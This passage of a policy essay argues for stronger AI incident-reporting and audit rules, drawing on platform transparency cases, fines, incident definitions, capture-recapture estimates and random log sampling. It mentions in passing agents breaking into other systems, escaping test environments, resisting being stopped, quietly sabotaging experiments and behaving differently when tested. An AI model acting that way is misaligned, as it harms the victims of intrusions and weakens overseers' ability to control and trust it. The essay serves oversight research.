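The EU's maximum penalty is 1,500 times New York's for a first violation. New York's maximum is higher for later violations, but the state would still need to prove about 500 violations to reach the EU's maximum. The gap is smaller for smaller companies. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, New York's $1 million is 0.2% of revenue and the EU's maximum is about 3%, or about 15 times as much.

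These are maximum fines, and regulators often fine companies much less. A developer publicly found to have lied about safety could also lose customers or investors, so even a small fine may still deter. But that damage is greatest when people hear about the violation, and a company deciding whether to hide a bad test result will also consider how likely anyone is to find it. With a one in ten chance of being caught, the expected fine for a first violation in New York is at most $100,000, while delaying a major release by even a day could cost a company of this size far more.

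### ChatGPT comes under the Digital Services Act

In August, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine, which brings OpenAI under the same EU law as X and TikTok. ChatGPT has 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation.

From the end of December, OpenAI must keep a repository of any ads ChatGPT shows in the EU. It must also assess the service's risks, publish transparency reports, give eligible researchers access to data and pay for a yearly audit. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide revenue, or $3 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue.

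The DSA regulates ChatGPT as a service, while the AI Act regulates the models behind it. The ad repository that OpenAI will have to publish won't show whether a model can help someone build a weapon, but it will give outsiders at least one disclosure they can check for themselves. Researchers could compare the repository with the ads that volunteers see in ChatGPT, as they have done with Facebook and Instagram. They would need to take more care with privacy, since a screenshot of an ad in ChatGPT may also show what the volunteer was asking about.

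The first audit will take longer. If it follows the schedule of the first platforms' audits, it will become public in early 2028, about when Illinois begins to require audits of developers' safety disclosures.

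## What the cases share, where AI differs and what disclosure rules should require

From the end of December, OpenAI will have to follow disclosure rules for platforms as well as those for AI developers. Researchers had already argued that lawmakers could learn from platforms when regulating AI. In *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) wrote that platforms' transparency reports usefully gather information in one place. But each company chose what to report, used its own format and often didn't explain how it calculated its figures. The paper proposed that all AI developers report on the same 100 points, taken from the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Appel (2025), in *Position*, also recommended giving researchers access and taking a more global view.

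The EU's common template for platforms has since tested part of this idea. It made reports easier to compare, but some still differed widely from the EU's database. Standard questions help, but readers also need a way to check the answers.

### Six failures and the cases that avoided them

| Failure | Cases that show it | Cases that avoided it |
|---|---|---|
| Vague scope | Facebook's rules on issue ads, the White House pledges | The EU's ad repositories, which must hold every ad |
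| Self-declared facts | Payers' names on Facebook, undeclared influencer ads on TikTok | Taiwan, which made Meta verify advertisers |
| No independent ground truth | Platforms' counts of removed posts, AI developers' internal tests | Repository checks against ads in volunteers' feeds |
| Predictable checks | Searches for scam ads in Japan | Taiwan's scans and citizens' reports |
| Weak or late penalties | Repeat violators on Facebook, the EU's case against X | Taiwan's threat of $180,000 per unverified scam ad |
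| Uneven coverage between countries | Facebook's missed political ads in Malaysia, scam ads that moved out of Taiwan | The United Kingdom, where Meta and TikTok extended much of their EU systems |

Fixing one failure was rarely enough. Facebook had a clear rule for parties and candidates but still missed most of their undeclared ads, and Meta still hasn't fully complied after Washington State won a judgment against it. The EU's repositories cover every ad, but advertisers can still enter a false name for the payer.

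Taiwan came closest to success, probably because it dealt with several failures at once, although some of the scam ads moved to other countries. One country's experience isn't enough to determine which measure had the most effect.

In most of the cases, people found the faults by comparing two records, such as an ad repository and users' feeds, or two of Facebook's own reports. Other errors may have gone unnoticed because no second record contradicted them. An AI developer's safety disclosures could therefore look more accurate than a platform's simply because outsiders have less to compare them with.

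Coverage between countries is uneven for AI too. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which excludes the United States and China, found that a rule on reporting serious incidents was the one most often missing. The paper counted 44 relevant provisions in the United Kingdom, but only two concerned incident reporting. Some of the provisions it counted are only recommendations.

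### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Ads are so numerous and easy to count that a few thousand mistakes hardly affect the overall view of a platform's advertising. An AI developer may have only a few serious incidents in a year, and missing one could matter more than missing a million ads.

It is also hard to define a single incident. The break-in at Hugging Face could count as one incident or as hundreds, one for each agent. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists what counts as one incident and how to count a recurring failure among the unsettled questions.

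Users see a platform's ads, but outsiders don't see an AI developer's internal tests or unreleased models. Even the developer may not know what has happened. A platform has a record of every ad it delivers, whereas Anthropic found its fourth case of unauthorised access months after the event. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. An AI developer can therefore file an incomplete report in good faith.

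Ranking developers by the number of incidents they report is therefore risky. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, points out that companies that invest more in detection find more violations, so a developer with 40 reported incidents may be more careful than one with four.

Secrecy is also easier to justify in AI, because details of a weapons test or a gap in monitoring could help someone cause harm. That risk is a reason to keep some details from the public, but a weaker reason to keep them from a regulator who can store them securely.

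AI disclosures are easier to check in one respect. An ad may disappear when its campaign ends, but many people can test a released model and repeat the test if they disagree. If the developer has published the weights, testers can keep a copy indefinitely. Retesting has limits, because a model may behave differently when it detects a test, and safeguards can hide its capabilities. Retesting also can't show what happened inside the company.

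### Which events developers should report

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that California's law did not cover the Hugging Face break-in and that the only outside investigation had narrow terms. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and could address only seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public.

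Like the American state laws, the EU AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by harm that has already happened. A better rule would list events that an observer can recognise without first judging how dangerous they were:

- a model or agent enters someone else's computer system without the owner's permission;
- an agent gets out of a test environment;
- someone steals or alters model weights;
- staff try to stop a model and can't.

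Developers would have to report these events even if they caused no harm. They would have to report the most serious ones quickly but could put the rest in a quarterly list. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests deadlines from 24 hours for the most severe incidents to 15 days for the mildest.

When a disclosure rule covers only some kinds of harm, others can go unreported, as investor disclosure shows. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and can be liable for misleading statements. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka et al., 2026) compared these filings with 1,901 publicly known AI incidents. In half the cases, the company had not disclosed that type of risk before the incident or in its next regular filing.

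The filings covered the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media or elections. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. They didn't necessarily break the law, since a harm to other people may never cost investors anything.

The main objection to a wide definition is the extra work, which Sidhu and colleagues note falls on both developers and authorities, especially if officials have to read every report. OpenAI could easily submit a short entry for each of the 80 or more losses of control it told California about, but a rule that covered every blocked action by every agent could produce millions of entries.

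A sensible limit would be to require a report only when an agent gets past a boundary. The law should define the most important boundaries itself, because a company that set all of its own could give its agents very broad permissions and have almost no breaches to report. It should also treat linked events with the same cause as one incident and require the developer to state how many agents and systems were involved.

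### Fixed fields and old versions

Each incident report should have the same fields, including when the incident began, when and how the developer detected it, which model was involved, what the model reached, what harm followed and which safeguards failed. The fields need precise definitions. The European Commission's template asks for an incident's "end date", which Sidhu and colleagues note could mean either when the company fixed the system or when the harm stopped. People filing reports should also be able to mark a date as known, estimated or unknown, because requiring exact dates encourages guessing.

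For safety tests, the most useful field would be a complete list of the tests run on a model, with the result of each or a reason for withholding it. A developer that ran ten tests and published eight would then have to list the other two or make a false statement. The public version could describe a sensitive test in general terms, such as "a test of whether the model helps with biological weapons", and the regulator could receive the details.

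Companies may still fill in every field and say very little. Allmendinger and colleagues describe research in which companies' cybersecurity risk disclosures had been associated with later breaches. That link weakened after official guidance in 2011 led companies to disclose these risks whether or not they were particularly exposed. AI developers could do the same if they are required to describe possible risks. Requiring them to report what happened, when, and to which model leaves less room for standard warnings, though someone still has to check the answers.

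Developers should also keep every version of their safety frameworks and system cards online, with dates and a record of changes. Readers could then spot changes such as xAI's removal of its danger thresholds without saving their own copies. Keeping old documents online costs almost nothing. If one turns out to contain dangerous information, the developer could remove the dangerous passage, leave a notice in its place and give the regulator the original.

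A stronger rule would require developers to keep the models themselves for a few years, so that an auditor could repeat an old test. This would cost more and create another copy that thieves could steal. It is probably worthwhile only for models that come close to a danger threshold.

### Reports from developers and from outsiders

The people who notice an incident often don't work for the developer, as in the Hugging Face attack. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends requiring developers to report incidents and allowing members of the public to report them too. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* also recommends that governments support independent incident databases, so that officials can compare them with company reports.

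Outsiders sometimes make mistakes or exaggerate, so a regulator shouldn't punish a developer based on their reports alone. But if the developer and outsiders report separately, a regulator can estimate how many incidents neither has reported. Biologists use the same method to estimate the size of animal populations.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer reports 40 incidents in a year, outsiders find 30, and 12 appear on both lists.

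1. The developer reported 12 of the 30 incidents that outsiders found, or 40%.
2. If it also reported 40% of the incidents that outsiders missed, then its 40 reports are 40% of the total.
3. The estimated total is 40 ÷ 0.4 = 100.

The two lists together contain 58 different incidents (40 + 30 − 12), so about 42 are on neither.

This estimate assumes that both lists cover the same period and define an incident the same way, and that officials can tell when two reports describe the same event. If officials miss some matches, the estimated total will be too high. The estimate is also imprecise because the numbers are small. With 10 matches instead of 12, it would be 120, and with 14 it would be about 86.

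The two lists must also be independent. If developers report incidents because they have read about them in the news, the lists will overlap too much and the estimated total will be too low. Comparing public databases raises the same problem. Two of the best known, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor, probably draw on many of the same sources, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026).

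The most troublesome assumption is that all incidents are equally easy to notice. An agent that breaks into another company's servers leaves a victim who may complain, while one that quietly sabotages an internal experiment may not. Here is a case in which outsiders find only the easy ones:

| | Easy to notice | Hard to notice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happened | 75 | 125 | 200 |
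| Reported by the developer | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Found by outsiders | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| On both lists | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The two lists have the same lengths and overlap as before, so the estimate is still 100, but there were actually 200 incidents. Because outsiders could test the developer's reporting only on the incidents that were easy to notice, it seems to have reported 40% of them when it reported only 20%.

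A regulator should therefore usually treat the estimate as a minimum. It would be too high if outsiders mostly found incidents the developer was trying to hide, but it seems more likely to be too low when outsiders rely on victims and news reports. If a developer has reported 40 incidents, even a rough minimum of 100 would be a good reason to inspect its internal records.

### Random samples from internal logs

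An auditor can look for unreported incidents by drawing a random sample from the developer's internal incident log and checking whether the developer reported each one. Suppose the log contains several thousand reportable incidents and the developer failed to report 5% of them. A random sample of 60 would include at least one unreported incident about 95% of the time, because the chance that all 60 were reported is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 0.046.

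| Share of incidents unreported | Chance that a sample of 60 includes one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.8% | 29 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |

The number of entries an auditor needs to sample depends very little on the size of a large log, so auditing a huge developer needn't take much longer than auditing a smaller one. If the log has only 40 or 80 entries, the auditor should read them all.

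If an auditor checks a sample of 60 incidents and finds no omissions, the developer probably left fewer than about 5% of its incidents unreported, but it may not have reported them all. This calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every omission in the sample. If 5% of incidents are unreported and the auditor overlooks half of the omissions, the chance of finding at least one falls from 95% to 78%.

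The auditor must choose the sample, because a company could pick 60 incidents that it knows it reported. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger et al., 2025) distinguishes random samples from convenience samples, which consist of whatever is easiest to obtain. The rules for audits under the EU's Digital Services Act already recognise sampling and require auditors to justify their sample sizes and methods. AI laws could also require that the sample be random and that the developer not know in advance which entries the auditor will choose.

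The log itself may be incomplete, and a sample of it can't include an incident that nobody recorded. The auditor could look for such incidents in the raw transcripts of what models did, but a random sample would probably miss rare ones. If four transcripts out of 481 million showed a serious break-in, a random sample of a million would have less than a 1% chance of including any of them. To find such rare events, auditors need targeted searches, preferably with software the developer didn't write, and they need employees who can tell them where to look.

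*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends random samples of logs as one of several safeguards against selective disclosure. It very roughly estimates that a limited audit lasting a few weeks to a few months would cost $300,000 to $600,000. A deeper audit, with internal documents and staff interviews, might cost $1 million or more, and continuous oversight could cost several million a year. A $1 million audit would cost a developer with $500 million in revenue 0.2% of that revenue. Much smaller companies might struggle to pay for one, which is a reason to keep the revenue thresholds in the American laws.

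Developers can reasonably worry that auditors will leak their secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on company premises or devices, and that different auditors see different parts of the most sensitive material. Anthropic already hosts METR's staff on similar terms.

How much access auditors need depends on what they are trying to find out. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied how many questions they could ask a model and how much of its internal activity they could see. More questions and more computing power helped more than internal access when the task was to estimate whether a model treated two groups differently, but internal access was decisive for detecting that a developer had swapped the model's real answer for another. Both experiments used small models built for the purpose, so the results may not carry over to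 the largest systems. But they suggest that when an auditor suspects a developer of faking answers, the developer shouldn't be allowed to offer more test questions instead of internal access.

An audit can also become a box-ticking exercise, as some of the platform audits did. Anthropic has promised outside reviews, roughly once a year, of whether it follows its safety framework, but *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that these reviews cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A law should require auditors to repeat some of the developer's safety tests and compare its incident log with what it reported. Brundage and colleagues also want an independent body to inspect the auditors' work, and urge research into how to pay auditors without making them dependent on the companies they audit. A regulator could, for example, collect a fee from developers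 and assign the auditors itself.

### Protecting researchers and employees

Outside researchers need to know that a company won't sue them for testing its models in good faith, or close their accounts as Facebook did with the NYU Ad Observatory's team. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for researchers who follow established good practice.

Developers could object that a criminal might pose as a researcher to get help with a cyberattack. The protection for researchers should therefore have conditions, such as registering before dangerous tests, telling the developer about a serious flaw before publishing it, and not collecting other users' data. These would slow some research, but ordinary tests of a public model wouldn't need registration.

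Employees need a safe way to report to the regulator and to any evaluator working with the company. Tomek Korbak's dispute with OpenAI shows why the protection should include evaluators. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points to aviation, where people can report safety problems confidentially and receive limited immunity. Employers have a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets, so the law should protect disclosure to named recipients who must keep the information confidential, but not publication of whatever an employee chooses. The immunity should cover honest mistakes but not deliberate sabotage.

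### Penalties that a large developer would notice

*To Create Transparency Regulation for Digital Platforms, Look to Lessons* (Ferguson, Mehta and Raman, 2025) recommends ongoing oversight as well as one-off penalties, because companies may treat fines as an operating cost and carry on as before. Scaling fines to revenue would also help. For a developer with $50 billion in revenue and a one in ten chance of being caught, a maximum fine of 3% of revenue would raise the expected cost of a first violation from $100,000 under New York's law to as much as $150 million.

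Large penalties can also lead companies to leave a market, as when Meta and Google stopped selling political ads in the EU. An AI developer has more to lose by leaving, because safety laws cover its main product. It might still delay releasing its newest model in a country with strict rules, which would be a real loss for people who wanted to use it.

More seriously, a company may stop looking for incidents if it expects a fine for each one it finds. The heaviest penalties should therefore be for concealing an incident or lying about it. A developer that discovers an honest mistake late but reports it promptly should pay little or nothing. One that knowingly leaves an omission uncorrected should pay more for each day it waits. Developers would still be liable for any harm an incident caused.

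### Compelled speech in the United States

American disclosure laws must also withstand First Amendment challenges. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) advises lawmakers to ask for facts about products rather than judgments on contested subjects. It discusses xAI's challenge to a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law for now, but said xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits".

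The judge applied a middle standard, under which the state must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and doesn't demand more than necessary. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). In a brief supporting the law, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the Knight Institute argues for a more relaxed standard when a law gives the public accurate information about commercial products.

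Letting companies file confidentially wouldn't necessarily avoid the First Amendment problem. *AI Model Facts*, a paper from the venture capital firm a16z, notes that a court has also applied the First Amendment to disclosures that only the government would see. The firm invests in AI companies and has an interest in lighter rules, but lawmakers should take the point seriously.

The reportable events listed above would probably be easier to defend than the definition now in state law. Whether an agent entered a server without permission is a question of fact. One of the law's existing categories depends on whether a model's deception shows a "materially increased catastrophic risk", a judgment that experts could dispute. Developers could still voluntarily publish their own risk judgments, and an auditor could assess them.

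### What companies can promise and what needs a law

Developers could adopt several of these provisions now.

| Provision | What a company can do voluntarily | What needs a law |
|---|---|---|
| Reportable events | Publish a definition and a list of incidents | One definition for every developer |
| Fixed fields and old versions | Use a shared template and keep every version online | A penalty for false entries or deleted versions |
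| Reports by two routes | Accept reports from outsiders and publish the number | A duty to report to an authority that also hears from the public |
| Random samples | Let an evaluator choose entries from its logs | An auditor that the company can't choose or veto |
| Researcher and employee channels | Promise not to ban, sue or dismiss people for good-faith reports | Protection that remains if the company changes its mind |
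| Penalties scaled to revenue | – | Fines and the power to investigate |

Voluntary disclosure is a good way to try out templates, since lawmakers don't yet know which fields will be most useful, but companies can stop disclosing. Bommasani and colleagues describe a steep decline in new voluntary transparency reporting by major platforms after 2021. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* similarly argues that legislation would prevent developers from withdrawing their disclosures as models become more powerful. Anthropic has a commercial interest in such legislation, because a law modelled on its own practices would cost it less than it would cost some rivals. The argument is still sound, since several developers have already weakened their published commitments.

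A voluntary trial can also become a way to postpone a law, as it did in Meta's plans for advertiser verification. To prevent this, lawmakers could set the date on which disclosure becomes compulsory before they start the trial. Companies could use the trial to show which fields don't work, but asking for another trial wouldn't delay that date.
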